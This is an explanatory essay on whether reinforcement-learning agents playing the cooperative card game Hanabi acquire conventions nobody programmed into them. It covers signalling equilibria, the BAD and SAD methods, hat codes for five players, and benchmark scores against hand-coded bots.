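# Can learned policies acquire conventions that nobody wrote into them? Evidence from cooperative games with hidden information

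## What a convention is and why Hanabi needs one

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who share one score. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own. They may not talk about the cards, so they learn about their own hands from a limited supply of hints and from watching what the others do. Because hints are limited, good teams give actions meanings beyond those in the rules. Players write these extra meanings down and teach them. H-Group, a community of online players, has a guide for newcomers, *The Beginner's Guide*, that takes about an hour to study.

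Hanabi became a common test for machine learning after *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as one and released software for it. Programmers write extra meanings into some computer players. Others start from random play and train only on the score. It is an open question how far these players develop extra meanings of their own, and how an observer could tell.

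### The rules, and the shortage of hints

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour contains three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game each player holds five cards. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum score is 25.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Play a card.** If it is the next card its colour needs, it joins the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.
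- **Discard a card.** This returns one hint token to the supply, which starts at eight and can never exceed eight.
- **Give a hint.** This costs a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has taken one last turn. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero. Much research instead counts the cards played up to that point, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

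Bard and colleagues calculate that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Half of the 50 cards are surplus, and discarding one earns a hint token. But the players still hold ten cards when the deck runs out and can play at most two of them, so at least eight surplus cards never earn a token. That leaves at most 17 useful discards. The team also starts with eight tokens and can earn four for completed stacks (the fifth stack ends the game), which brings the total to 29.

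Fully identifying a card takes both its colour and its rank, so identifying 25 cards takes 50 facts. Having only 29 hints does not prove that this is impossible, because one hint can settle a fact about several cards at once, and a player can sometimes deduce the rest by counting the cards in view. The comparison is generous to the team, though, because it gets 29 hints only if it never wastes a card on a failed play, and it must use some of them to warn a partner against throwing away the last copy of a card. The value of a hint also depends on timing. Pointing out four blue cards conveys more facts than pointing out a single 1, but early in the game the partner can play the 1 at once. The players' help page on Board Game Arena, a site for online play, says there are too few tokens to give the colour and number of every card, so a team has to agree on how to interpret its hints.

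### What "red" can mean

Suppose that on the first turn Alice tells Bob that his second card is red. Under the rules, Bob now knows that this card is red and that his other four are not. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call this grounded information, meaning that it holds whatever Alice's reason for the hint, even if she picked it at random. If Bob sees no red card in Alice's hand, his card is equally likely to be any of the ten reds in the deck. Three of those are 1s, so playing it would succeed three times in ten and lose a life the other seven.

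Now suppose the two have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable. The same hint tells Bob that he holds the red 1, and he can play it safely after one token instead of two. Nothing in the rules has changed. The difference lies in the hands on which Alice would have given this hint. Let *p* be the chance that she says "red" when the card is a 1, and *q* the chance that she says it when the card is anything else. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Bob's card is playable is 3*p* / (3*p* + 7*q*). If her choice does not depend on the card's rank, *p* equals *q* and the answer is the grounded 30%. If she never names an unplayable card, *q* is zero and the answer is 100%. If she is ten times likelier to name a playable card than an unplayable one, it is about 81%, so a convention that partners follow loosely is still worth a good deal. (The distance between the literal forecast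 and what happens at the table is the basis of a measure that Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose.)

The hints that Alice chose not to give are also informative. Bard and colleagues describe a player who holds a playable red 1 and a yellow 1 that is no longer useful. A hint of "1" would point to both cards, so the partner says "red" to single out the playable one. The player may also suspect that another card in the hand is an unplayable 1, since otherwise the partner would naturally have named the rank.

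Players can do some of this without prior agreement. Beginners signal playable cards in their first game, as the same authors observe, and they confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified, because they ask themselves why anyone would have mentioned the card. This reasoning fails when several readings are equally reasonable. "Red" could mean "play this card" or "keep this card, it is the last of its kind", and a player who mistakes one meaning for the other loses either a life or a card that the team needed.

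### A finesse, step by step

The finesse is a well-known human convention in which a hint about one card leads another player to play a different card that nobody has hinted. H-Group's *The Finesse* gives an example with three players, who take turns in the order Alice, Bob, Cathy. The red stack is at 2. Cathy holds the red 4, and Bob's newest card, unknown to him, is the red 3.

1. Alice tells Cathy that one of her cards is red. The grounded content is only that.
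2. Bob can see that Cathy's card is the red 4, which does not fit yet. In this team a hint of this sort means "play", so Cathy is liable to take the card for the red 3. Unless Alice has blundered, she must be counting on someone to play the real red 3 first.
3. Bob sees no hinted red 3 in another hand. If he had a hinted card of his own that might be the red 3, he would play that. He has none, so he infers that the red 3 is among his unhinted cards.
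4. The team has agreed that in such cases the card is the newest unhinted one. Bob plays it without having received a single hint about it, and it is the red 3.
5. Cathy sees Bob play an unhinted card directly after a hint addressed to her. The explanation is that her red card comes next in line. She concludes that it is the red 4 and plays it.

The team has played two cards using one token. But if Bob discards instead, Cathy goes on believing that she holds the red 3, and if she plays that card, the team loses a life and a red 4.

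The finesse in this example rests on a simpler convention, that a colour hint means "play". Without it, Alice's hint would give Bob nothing to explain. Step 4 also depends on agreement. Bob can work out from Alice's intentions that he has the red 3 somewhere, but not which card to play, since the players could just as well have agreed on the oldest card as the newest. Bard and colleagues think that players could work out a finesse with no established conventions, by assuming that their partners mean to be helpful. Even so, their version has the missing card in "a predictable position", so players still need some basis for predicting where it is.

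With two players there is no Cathy to rescue, but they can still use a related device called indirect reference, in which a player plays a card right after a hint that pointed to a different one. Players can also signal with a discard. *A Cooperative Benchmark* gives the example of a partner who deliberately discards a red 2 that she knows is valuable. The only sensible explanation is that the other player is holding the second red 2.

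### Defining a convention

A policy is a rule, learned or written, that maps what a player has seen so far to an action. The team's joint policy, viewed as a way of conveying information through actions, is a protocol. Bard and colleagues use the word convention for the parts of a protocol that interrelate, and say that a convention can be thought of technically as a set of constraints on the policy. How a partner should respond to a signal depends on every other situation in which the same signal occurs, so a hint has no conventional meaning in isolation.

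Part of that dependence concerns signals that a player does not give. Suppose a team always warns a partner whose oldest unhinted card is the last copy of something it needs. Then a turn without a warning means that the oldest card is safe to discard. The missing hint reveals nothing about that card under the rules alone, but the convention makes it as useful as a hint without using a token. The warning and the habit of discarding the oldest card also depend on each other. If Alice stops giving warnings while Bob continues to discard his oldest card, the team will throw away cards it cannot replace. Hu and colleagues describe how such conventions can build on one another. Once a hint means "play", a player can signal that something else is more urgent by *not* playing the hinted card.

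David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gave the classic philosophical account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises it, a convention is an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows the regularity, expects the others to, and prefers that everyone follow it provided nearly everyone does. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and some incompatible regularity would have worked if they had settled on it instead. All of this is common knowledge among them. Driving on the right is the usual example. Playing the newest card in a finesse also fits, because no player gains by being the only one to switch to the oldest, but the team would have lost nothing if everyone had started with the oldest.

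Lewis defined convention for people, in terms of what they expect, prefer and know. It would be awkward to have to settle whether a trained network does any of these before studying its conventions. Tyler Burge's criticism of Lewis, one of the standard ones, avoids this problem. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that they still speak by convention, because historical accident produced their language and, with similar effort, they could have learned another that did the same job. This version of convention applies fairly directly to machines. Researchers can repeat the same training from a different random start and see whether a different but equally good regularity emerges.

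A protocol can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two people each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. A pair that always pulls the seventh lever has a convention in Lewis's sense, but the convention has no parts that could depend on one another. Conversely, a protocol might have many parts that depend on one another but not be arbitrary, because it is the only good one available. For Hanabi, a convention is usefully defined as a part of a protocol whose pieces depend on one another, so that an action means more than its literal content.

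*ConventionPlay* (2026) instead treats a convention as a feature of joint behaviour, where knowing that feature is enough for two players to coordinate. It identifies conventions by checking which policies score well together. This method is easy to apply to a large collection of policies, but a score does not show what any particular hint meant.

### Learning from the score

In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions, receives observations and rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy to raise the total reward it can expect. The policies are usually neural networks, and learning changes their weights. In a cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. Each player *i* has a policy that gives the probability of each action given that player's own history of observations and actions, and training searches for the joint policy with the highest expected return, *J* = E[Σ γᵗ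 *r*ₜ], where *r*ₜ is the team's reward at step *t* and γ is a factor, at most 1, that can discount later rewards. No term in this expression rewards communication itself, so a hint raises the expected return only if it leads to more cards on the stacks.

In self-play, the learning process controls every player during training, and the usual test keeps the same players together. Cross-play teams a policy from one training run with a policy from another. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train the same program several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the average score of the original teams with that of the mixed ones. They read a large difference as a sign that the policies rely on arbitrary conventions formed in training. In the lever game, the simplest case, a pair trained together earns the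 full point every time, while two players who settled on their levers separately match about one time in ten.

When Bard and colleagues say that their learning programs acquire a policy without explicitly encoding conventions, they are drawing a contrast with hand-coded bots, whose programmers wrote rules such as "a hint generally means play". The phrase rules out any line of code, and by extension any written prompt, that states what a hint is to mean beyond its literal content. It leaves in a good deal:

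- The program has the rules of the game and the score.
- By default the software hands each player a running record of what past hints imply about the cards, including what a card cannot be. This is grounded information, already worked out.
- The players train together, for up to 20 billion turns in the largest runs.
- The players share one set of network weights. In some of the programs each also receives a number that identifies its seat, which allows for some specialisation.

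When the partners share weights, training that changes how the network gives hints also changes the weights that determine how it responds to them. This link, which two people inventing a protocol lack, makes agreement easier to reach but does not specify what the partners will agree on, so conventions that emerge this way still count as unwritten. A policy trained to imitate records of human games is harder to classify, because nobody states the conventions to it, but they came from people rather than from training to maximize the score.

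### Three separate claims

Bard and colleagues write that speaking of a learned policy's conventions is "merely a convenient abstraction to aid discussion". Whether it is more than that depends on which of three claims one means.

- **Learned policies have conventions.** Their actions carry more than grounded information, and partners act on the surplus. A single private code would be enough to make this true.
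- **The conventions interrelate.** What one signal is worth depends on how the policy uses the others, as the finesse depends on the plain play hint. Evidence for this has to show what happens to the rest of the protocol when one piece changes or disappears.
- **Someone outside the training run shares them.** That could be a policy from another run or a human player. A protocol can be intricate and effective and still be useless to everyone who did not train with it.

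Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a drop in score after a change of partners shows that a convention existed, but not what it was, where in the game it operated or whether people have it too. A good score with a new partner is also ambiguous, because two policies can do well together either by using the same conventions or by hardly relying on any.

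## Theory: why a protocol is hard to learn one action at a time

A program that learns only from the score has to find its conventions by trial and error. This is harder than finding a good move, because a signal doesn't improve the score until the partner responds to it, and the partner gains nothing by responding until someone uses the signal. The difficulty appears even in a game with two cards.

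### Two cards and two signals

Player 1 looks at a card, which is equally likely to be A or B, and sends one of two signals, x or y. Sending x doesn't change the team's score, and sending y lowers it by 1 point. Player 2 sees the signal but not the card, and guesses which card it is. A correct guess adds 10 points to the team's score. Neither signal has any literal content, unlike a Hanabi hint.

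Suppose that Player 1 always sends x and Player 2 always guesses A. Half the guesses are right, so the team averages 5 points. Now let the players try using y to mean B:

- **Player 1 changes alone**, sending y whenever the card is B. Player 2 still guesses A, so the team pays for y on half the deals and gets nothing in return. The average falls to 4.5.
- **Player 2 changes alone**, guessing B after y. Player 1 never sends y, so the average stays at 5.
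- **Both change.** Every guess is right, the team pays for y on half the deals, and the average rises to 9.5.

The full set of fixed rules gives these averages:

| Player 1 sends | Player 2 always guesses A | Always guesses B | A after x, B after y | B after x, A after y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always x | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| y on B only | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| y on A only | 4.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 9.5 |
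| always y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The starting pair of rules is an equilibrium because neither player can raise the score by changing only their own rule. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium, since the signals carry no information and nobody heeds them. The older name, for games like this one where signaling can lower the score, is a pooling equilibrium. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), every game in which messages don't directly affect payoffs has a babbling equilibrium.

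An obvious way to train a team is to improve one player at a time while holding the others fixed. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, point out that this always reaches an equilibrium, but one that can be arbitrarily far below the team's best possible score. With a hundred equally likely cards and a signal for each that can be sent without penalty, a team whose signals carry no information would average 0.1 points, while a team that used them to identify the cards would average 10.

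A formula covers the whole table, along with every rule that involves chance. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that Player 1 sends y on card A and on card B. Let *g* and *h* be the probabilities that Player 2 guesses B after x and after y. The average score is then

*V* = 5 + 5(*b* − *a*)(*h* − *g*) − (*a* + *b*)/2.

The middle term is the team's entire gain from communicating. It is the product of how differently Player 1 treats the two cards and how differently Player 2 treats the two signals. If either difference is zero, a small change in the other gains the team nothing.

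Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, derived the same product for a similar game, in which the speaker loses some reward by signalling and the listener by listening. Both differences start near zero, so at first they change only by random drift. But the penalties apply from the first round, and the learners tend to give up signalling and listening before any meaning has formed. Over 1,000 simulated runs, learners that did not model each other reached agreement less often as the penalties rose. The paper's conclusion that a learner seems to need a model of its partner's goals may not apply to Hanabi, because it depends on the players having separate rewards. The paper describes standard methods as safe to use when the players share one reward.

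### What a random trial measures

Many learning programs explore by a rule called ε-greedy. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, known as the greedy action, but with probability ε it picks one at random. Suppose both players in the babbling team explore with ε = 0.1. When the card is B, Player 1 tries y on 5% of deals. Player 2 also guesses B on 5% of deals, whatever the signal. So when the card is B, y earns an average of 10 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.5 points, and x earns 0.5.

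These estimates put y one point below x. They are accurate for Player 1's current partner, but they don't show what y could be worth with a partner who responded to it differently. Once in every 400 deals of card B, the two random choices coincide and the team scores 9, but the average already includes those deals. Sending y is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a B guess by more than ten percentage points, and Player 1 can't bring that about alone, however many trials it runs.

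Bard and colleagues warn that in Hanabi, too, a learner that explores one action at a time can misjudge a signal, because the signal's value depends on situations that the trial doesn't include. Sending y on card B is valuable only if Player 1 does not send y on card A, but a trial on card B doesn't involve card A.

Player 2 has a similar problem. When the cards are equally likely, B becomes the better guess after y as soon as Player 1 sends y slightly more often on B than on A. At the babbling equilibrium, Player 2 is indifferent about how to respond to a stray y, so it could start guessing B by accident, and Player 1 would then find that the signal works. This way out of the equilibrium disappears when the cards are slightly unequal. If A turns up on 60% of deals, Player 2 should keep guessing A after y until Player 1 is one and a half times as likely to send y when the card is B as when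 it is A, so smaller steps towards a convention bring no extra reward.

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason babbling can be stable. When the listener has a single best action without communication, it does best to ignore messages that are close to random. Programmers often reward randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker back towards random messages.

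One experiment tested the idea with a task in which a speaker sees a picture of a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 messages. A listener sees the message and a different digit, and both earn a point if the listener names the sum. The two networks trained separately, with no shared weights. In 50 unaided runs, they never learned to communicate, and their final reward was 0.1, which is what they could achieve without messages.

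The researchers then added a term to the training objective that favoured speakers whose messages varied with what they saw, and 98% of runs succeeded. A term that favoured listeners whose actions varied with the message worked in 88% of runs, and the two together worked in all of them. Neither term specifies what any message should mean. Each keeps one factor of the product away from zero, which gives the other player something to learn from. In a longer task, where one player has to tell another which tunnel contains treasure, useful communication emerged in 28% of runs without either term and 94% with both. Even with both terms, many teams settled for a poor protocol, such as reporting on only one tunnel. Learners can escape babbling unaided in some tasks, but a team that escapes may settle on the first protocol that works.

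Hanabi is easier to start learning than these games because the literal information in a hint is useful before any convention exists. From there, a team could reach "red means play this red card" in fairly small steps. Meanings that the literal information does not support, such as using a red hint to tell the partner to play a card that is not red, are as hard to learn as the conventions in these other games.

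### Equally good conventions

The score 9.5 appears twice in the table because the team does just as well if y means A and x means B. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same pair of solutions in the simplest signalling game, with two states, two messages and two actions. The rules favour neither solution, so small chance differences early in training determine which one a team learns. If Player 1 learned one convention and Player 2 the other, every guess is wrong and the average score is −0.5, below the 5 points that a team earns by never signalling.

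In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) ran this experiment on a three-player game called Tiny Hanabi. Chance deals hand A or hand B, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 sends one of two signals, with no penalty for either, and Players 2 and 3 each choose an action. Everyone gets 1 point if both actions match the hand and 0 otherwise.

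The players were trained with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method best known from poker. It repeatedly shifts each player towards actions that would have done better. MacQueen and Wright ran self-play 30 times from different random starting points, for 10,000 iterations each. Some runs settled on one meaning for the signals and some on the other. When they mixed players from different runs, the worst mixture scored about 1 point less than the original team, a loss equal to the whole prize. An average mixture would lose less. If the two conventions were equally common and each player came from a randomly chosen run, all three would agree one time in four, for an average score of 0.25. That is half of what a team gets by always choosing the action for hand A.

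The split between runs shows that the convention is arbitrary in Burge's sense. The two signals also depend on each other, since one can mean A only if the other means B. But this is about the least interdependence a convention could have, and far less than a finesse involves.

### BAD: trying out a whole mapping

If a signal's value depends on the entire scheme, one remedy is to have the program try out whole schemes. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called BAD that uses this idea and draws on earlier work in control theory.

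BAD keeps a public belief, a probability distribution over everyone's private cards that uses only information available to all the players. Each player can compute it separately and get the same answer. One can picture a coordinator who sees the public information but nobody's private cards. On each turn, play proceeds as follows:

1. The coordinator chooses a complete mapping that assigns one definite action to every set of private cards the acting player might be looking at.
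2. The acting player looks up the cards it actually sees and takes the action assigned to them.
3. Everyone observes the action and discards the possibilities for which the mapping would have given a different one.

During play, each player runs an identical copy of the coordinator, so no separate one is needed. The copies agree because they have identical inputs. When the method calls for a random choice of mapping, the players use a shared random seed.

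Write *f* for one possible set of private cards, *B*(*f*) for its probability before the action, π̂ for the mapping and *u* for the action. The update is

P(*f* | *u*, π̂) ∝ **1**[π̂(*f*) = *u*] × *B*(*f*).

The bracketed term is 1 if the mapping assigns action *u* to those cards and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

In the two-card game, the belief *B* starts at one half for each card. Suppose the coordinator picks "x on A, y on B" and Player 1 sends y. Card A gets 0 × ½ and card B gets 1 × ½, so after rescaling, card B has probability 1. If the mapping had been "y on A, x on B", the same signal would have given card A probability 1. Under "x on both", a signal of x leaves each card at one half. The belief therefore depends on what Player 1 would have done with the card it did not have.

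The update removes the obstacle that trapped the babbling team. Player 2 now has to learn only to guess the most likely card under the updated belief, which works for any mapping that tells the cards apart. Once Player 2 has learned this, even the first trials of "x on A, y on B" average 9.5, and the coordinator can compare that with 5 for "x on both". The team therefore needs only the coordinator's choice of mapping, instead of two simultaneous changes. The method also eases a conflict between exploring, which requires varied behaviour, and communicating, which requires predictable behaviour. The coordinator can choose a mapping at random, and the action will still reveal as much as that mapping allows.

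The drawback is that the number of mappings grows exponentially with the number of possible hands. Two cards and two signals give only four mappings, but a two-player Hanabi game can begin with any of 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, so BAD uses approximations. Its network produces action probabilities for each hand separately, and the shared seed turns them into one definite mapping. Its belief covers individual cards instead of whole hands, and in training the program estimates each belief update from 3,000 sampled hands.

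Sokota and colleagues report that these shortcuts keep BAD from finding the best policy even in games small enough to solve by exhaustive search. They also tested the idea without the shortcuts on six very small games. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action, solved all six using exact public beliefs and whole mappings. None of the five methods without a public belief solved more than four games. One of these, independent Q-learning, in which each player keeps its own estimates and treats its partners as part of the environment, solved three.

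Foerster and colleagues first tried BAD on a matrix game, a game whose payoffs are listed in a table. Each of two players receives a private card, 1 or 2. Player 1 takes one of three actions, and Player 2 sees that action before choosing its own. If both always choose the second action, they earn 8 points whatever the cards are. They can earn 10 on every deal, but only if Player 1's action reveals its card. BAD clearly outperformed an ordinary policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action according to the scores that follow. A variant of BAD also reinforced the actions that the mapping assigned to cards the player did not hold, but this added little.

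BAD's advantage on this game depends on the baseline. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, later found that independent Q-learning averages about 9.5 on the same game, which matches BAD. If a team that never signals can earn at most 8, an average of 9.5 requires at least three runs in four to have learned some signal. Agents with no belief update can therefore learn to signal in this game. The stronger evidence for the update comes from the six small games, where independent Q-learning failed half the time.

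### SAD: separating the signal from the noise

Exploration during training can break a sound convention even after it has formed. Suppose B turns up on only one deal in a hundred, and Player 1 has learned to send y on B and x on A. Without exploration, y would make B certain. With ε = 0.1, Player 1 also sends y by accident on 5% of the A deals, and these accidents outnumber the real signals by about five to one. The chance that y means B drops to 16%. Player 2 then does better to guess A when it sees y, so Player 1 gives up reward by sending y and gains nothing in return.

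Hu and Foerster describe the general case. If *u*\*(*f*) is the greedy action for cards *f* and there are |*U*| actions to choose from, an exploring player takes action *u* with probability

(1 − ε) **1**[*u*\*(*f*) = *u*] + ε/|*U*|.

The first term separates hands that call for this action from hands that do not. The second is the same for every hand, so it leaves some probability on hands that the player reading the signal should rule out. When ε = 1, the action reveals nothing about the hand. One of the programs in *The Hanabi Challenge* avoids the problem by cutting ε to zero over the first 1,000 training steps, but this also ends this kind of exploration almost at once.

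Hu and Foerster's own method, SAD, keeps the exploration but stops it from obscuring the player's signal to its partner. During training, the acting player produces two actions, an exploratory one that the game carries out and a greedy one that the player would have taken without exploring. The partner sees the exploratory action and receives the greedy one as an extra input on its next turn. In the example, when exploration produces y on card A, Player 2 also sees the greedy action x, so the accidental y no longer weakens the link between y and B. The terms containing ε drop out of the belief update, and what remains has the same form as BAD's.

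The extra input causes no difficulty after training, because the players no longer explore. The action a player takes is then the greedy action, and the program feeds it into both inputs. SAD relies on a recurrent network, which carries a memory from turn to turn, to learn what the partner's actions imply, rather than calculating a belief explicitly.

In the matrix game, adding the greedy action raised independent Q-learning's average score across 100 runs from about 9.5 to 9.97. Since nothing else changed, noise from exploration must have caused most of the shortfall there. SAD does not fix babbling, though, because the partner learns nothing from seeing a greedy action that is the same for both cards. SAD was among the methods that solved only four of Sokota and colleagues' six games, and Hu and Foerster acknowledge that it does not explicitly explore possible conventions.

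### Does BAD have a convention built in?

BAD's results count as evidence about unwritten conventions only if its programmers did not write one in. The belief update is a reason to doubt that they didn't, because it specifies exactly how each player draws conclusions from a partner's action.

Still, BAD's formula does not specify any meanings. It works equally well whether y goes with A, B or neither, and only training on the score selects among these mappings. A hand-coded rule such as "a hinted card is playable" fixes one meaning in advance. Bard and colleagues therefore group BAD with their other learning programs rather than with the hand-coded bots.

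The objection is that the update assumes much of what a convention has to achieve. Player 2 can rule out hands only because it already has the mapping that Player 1 is using. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this: the players train together, so the method treats every policy as known to all. During training, the partners can even tell from the shared seed which experiment is under way. The software thus gives BAD's players the equivalent of the common knowledge that Lewis required of people. If one of these players were paired in the two-card game with a stranger who used the mirror-image convention, the update would make that player certain of the wrong card.

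Foerster and colleagues compare the shared seed to the common ways of reasoning that people bring to card games. The comparison holds only partly, because two people who reason alike can still be unsure which of two equally good conventions the other has adopted, and BAD's players never face that uncertainty.

BAD does not explicitly encode a convention, if that means a programmer states what a signal conveys. But its programmers did guarantee that the partner will understand whatever mapping the training selects. BAD's results are therefore good evidence that training on the score can select meanings, but much weaker evidence that it can also teach a partner to read them. Independent Q-learning on the matrix game is better evidence for that, because it reached about the same average without a belief update or a shared mapping. SAD lies somewhere between the two. Its players get help in training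 that a real partner could not give, but afterwards they have only the visible actions and what their networks have learned to infer from them. They average about 24 points out of 25 in two-player Hanabi, as BAD's do.

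## Self-play scores against hand-coded bots

Judging an average of 24 points requires a comparison with other teams' scores. Bard and colleagues found that experienced human players, the natural comparison, were hard to measure. Online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records, and people can also read a partner's eye movements or hesitation. The researchers therefore compared their learning programs with bots whose programmers had written conventions into them. A learned policy that matches such a bot's score has made up for not being given the bot's conventions. It may have developed others, or it may play better in ways unrelated to conventions.

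### SmartBot and FireFlower

Hobbyists wrote the early bots, which, according to *Learned Belief Search* (2021), combined human conventions with some search.

SmartBot keeps track of what everyone publicly knows about each player's cards and compares this with what it can see. Suppose hints have narrowed one of its cards to the red 2 or the green 2, and only the red 2 is playable. If SmartBot sees one green 2 in Bob's hand and the other in Cathy's, it can tell that its own card is red. Neither partner can work this out, because neither can see their own green 2. SmartBot plays the card before anyone wastes a hint on it. SmartBot assumes that every player follows its rules, so it can draw false conclusions from the actions of a player who doesn't.

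FireFlower uses a set of human-style conventions and looks two steps ahead. For each possible action, it estimates how likely the partner is to make each response, rates the resulting positions, and picks the action with the best expected rating. The rating depends on what the players believe as well as the cards on the table. If a card in the partner's hand should be playable by the conventions, the position rates much higher when the card really is playable. FireFlower's creator designed it to win by reaching 25 points in as many games as possible, and cared less about the average score.

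### A hat code for five players

HatBot and WTFWThat use a different principle, taken from puzzles in which people must guess the colour of their own hat while seeing everyone else's. Cox and colleagues adapted the idea to Hanabi in 2015. Their simpler scheme, which HatBot uses, lets a player use one hint to tell all four partners what to do.

In a five-player game each player holds four cards. A partner can usefully play one of the four or discard one of the four, which makes eight possible recommendations. Number them 0 to 3 for playing the first to the fourth card, and 4 to 7 for discarding the first to the fourth. There are also eight types of hint, because Alice can address any of four partners and name either a colour or a rank. Number these 0 to 3 for a colour hint to Bob, Cathy, Dan or Eve, and 4 to 7 for a rank hint to the same four. (Bard and colleagues describe the general scheme;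 the numbering here is only an illustration.)

Suppose Alice wants Bob to play his third card, Cathy to discard her second, Dan to play his first and Eve to discard her fourth. These actions have the numbers 2, 5, 0 and 7, which add up to 14. Alice divides by 8 and gets a remainder of 6, and she signals this with a rank hint to Dan. Each partner then adds up the other three partners' numbers, subtracts the total from 6, and adds 8 as often as necessary to reach a number from 0 to 7.

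| Partner | Numbers the partner can see | Subtraction | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 5 + 0 + 7 = 12 | 6 − 12 = −6 | 2 | play third card |
| Cathy | 2 + 0 + 7 = 9 | 6 − 9 = −3 | 5 | discard second card |
| Dan | 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 | 6 − 14 = −8 | 0 | play first card |
| Eve | 2 + 5 + 0 = 7 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 7 | discard fourth card |

A choice among eight hints carries three bits of information, yet each of the four partners learns three bits about their own hand, because each already knows the other three partners' numbers and needs the hint only to work out their own. Someone who could see none of the hands would learn only the remainder that the hint encodes.

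The code works only if all the players would assign the same number to a given hand. Cathy has to work out Bob's number without seeing her own cards, so the rule that produces it can use only Bob's hand and public information. If Cathy gets his number wrong, she also gets her own instruction wrong.

The literal content of the hint hardly matters, because the code uses only the type of hint and the player Alice addresses. Alice may tell Dan that two of his cards are 4s, and Bob learns from this that he should play his third card. She could name any other rank in Dan's hand and send Bob the same message. Hat codes fit the definition of a convention very well, because their parts depend completely on one another and a different numbering would work equally well.

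WTFWThat uses a variant of Cox and colleagues' second scheme, which encodes facts about each partner's cards instead of recommended actions. It requires more bookkeeping but works with two to five players. Bard and colleagues think people could learn HatBot's code but not WTFWThat's. The blog post *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) describes a smaller code, in which one hint tells three partners whether their leftmost card is playable, and concludes that even this is impractical for people.

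Hat codes lose their advantage with two players, because each hint can benefit only one partner and the five-player scheme would have only two types of hint to convey ten possible recommendations. Hu and Foerster likewise attribute the poor two-player results of hat codes to the smaller choice of actions.

### The 2019 benchmark

Bard and colleagues tested two standard kinds of learning program. Rainbow combines several improvements to deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, or ACHA, learns a policy and an estimate of the expected score, using a recurrent network that retains information from earlier turns. For two-player games, the researchers also included BAD, which updates a shared belief after every action.

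Bard and colleagues set up two training regimes. Rainbow was limited to 100 million turns, to reward programs that learn efficiently. ACHA had no limit, and each learner trained for 20 billion turns. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, prove that no game of Hanabi can last more than 89 turns, so 20 billion turns is at least 220 million games, compared with about a million for Rainbow. ACHA also trained 30 to 50 learners at once and automatically adjusted their settings during training. Bard and colleagues estimate the computation at 100 years of processor time, which they think is probably too high.

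The table gives average scores out of 25, with a lost game counting as zero. Each learning program's score comes from its best training run.

| | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hand-coded* | | | | |
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | 22.56 | 21.05 | 21.78 | – |
| HatBot | – | – | – | 22.56 |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| *Learned* | | | | |
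| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |

With two players, BAD beat every hand-coded bot. ACHA scored below SmartBot and above FireFlower, although its lead of 0.17 points over FireFlower is not much larger than the standard error of 0.12. With three or more players, every hand-coded bot beat both learning programs. The gap was widest with five, where WTFWThat had a perfect score in 91.5% of games and ACHA in none.

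SmartBot and FireFlower give some idea of what human-style conventions can achieve, though experienced human teams are generally considered stronger, according to Bard and colleagues. They treat the hat-code scores as a lower bound on the best possible play, not as a guide to human performance. A learned policy could therefore have many useful conventions and still score far below WTFWThat.

### Why BAD has two scores

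BAD's two-player average also appears in the literature as 24.17. The two figures reflect the two ways of scoring a game in which the team loses its third life. Foerster and colleagues count the cards played, which gives 24.174. If such games score zero, the same policy averages 23.917. The choice affects the hand-coded bots too:

| Two players | Counting the cards played | Counting lost games as zero |
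|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 23.09 | 22.99 |
| FireFlower | 23.37 | 22.56 |
| BAD | 24.17 | 23.92 |

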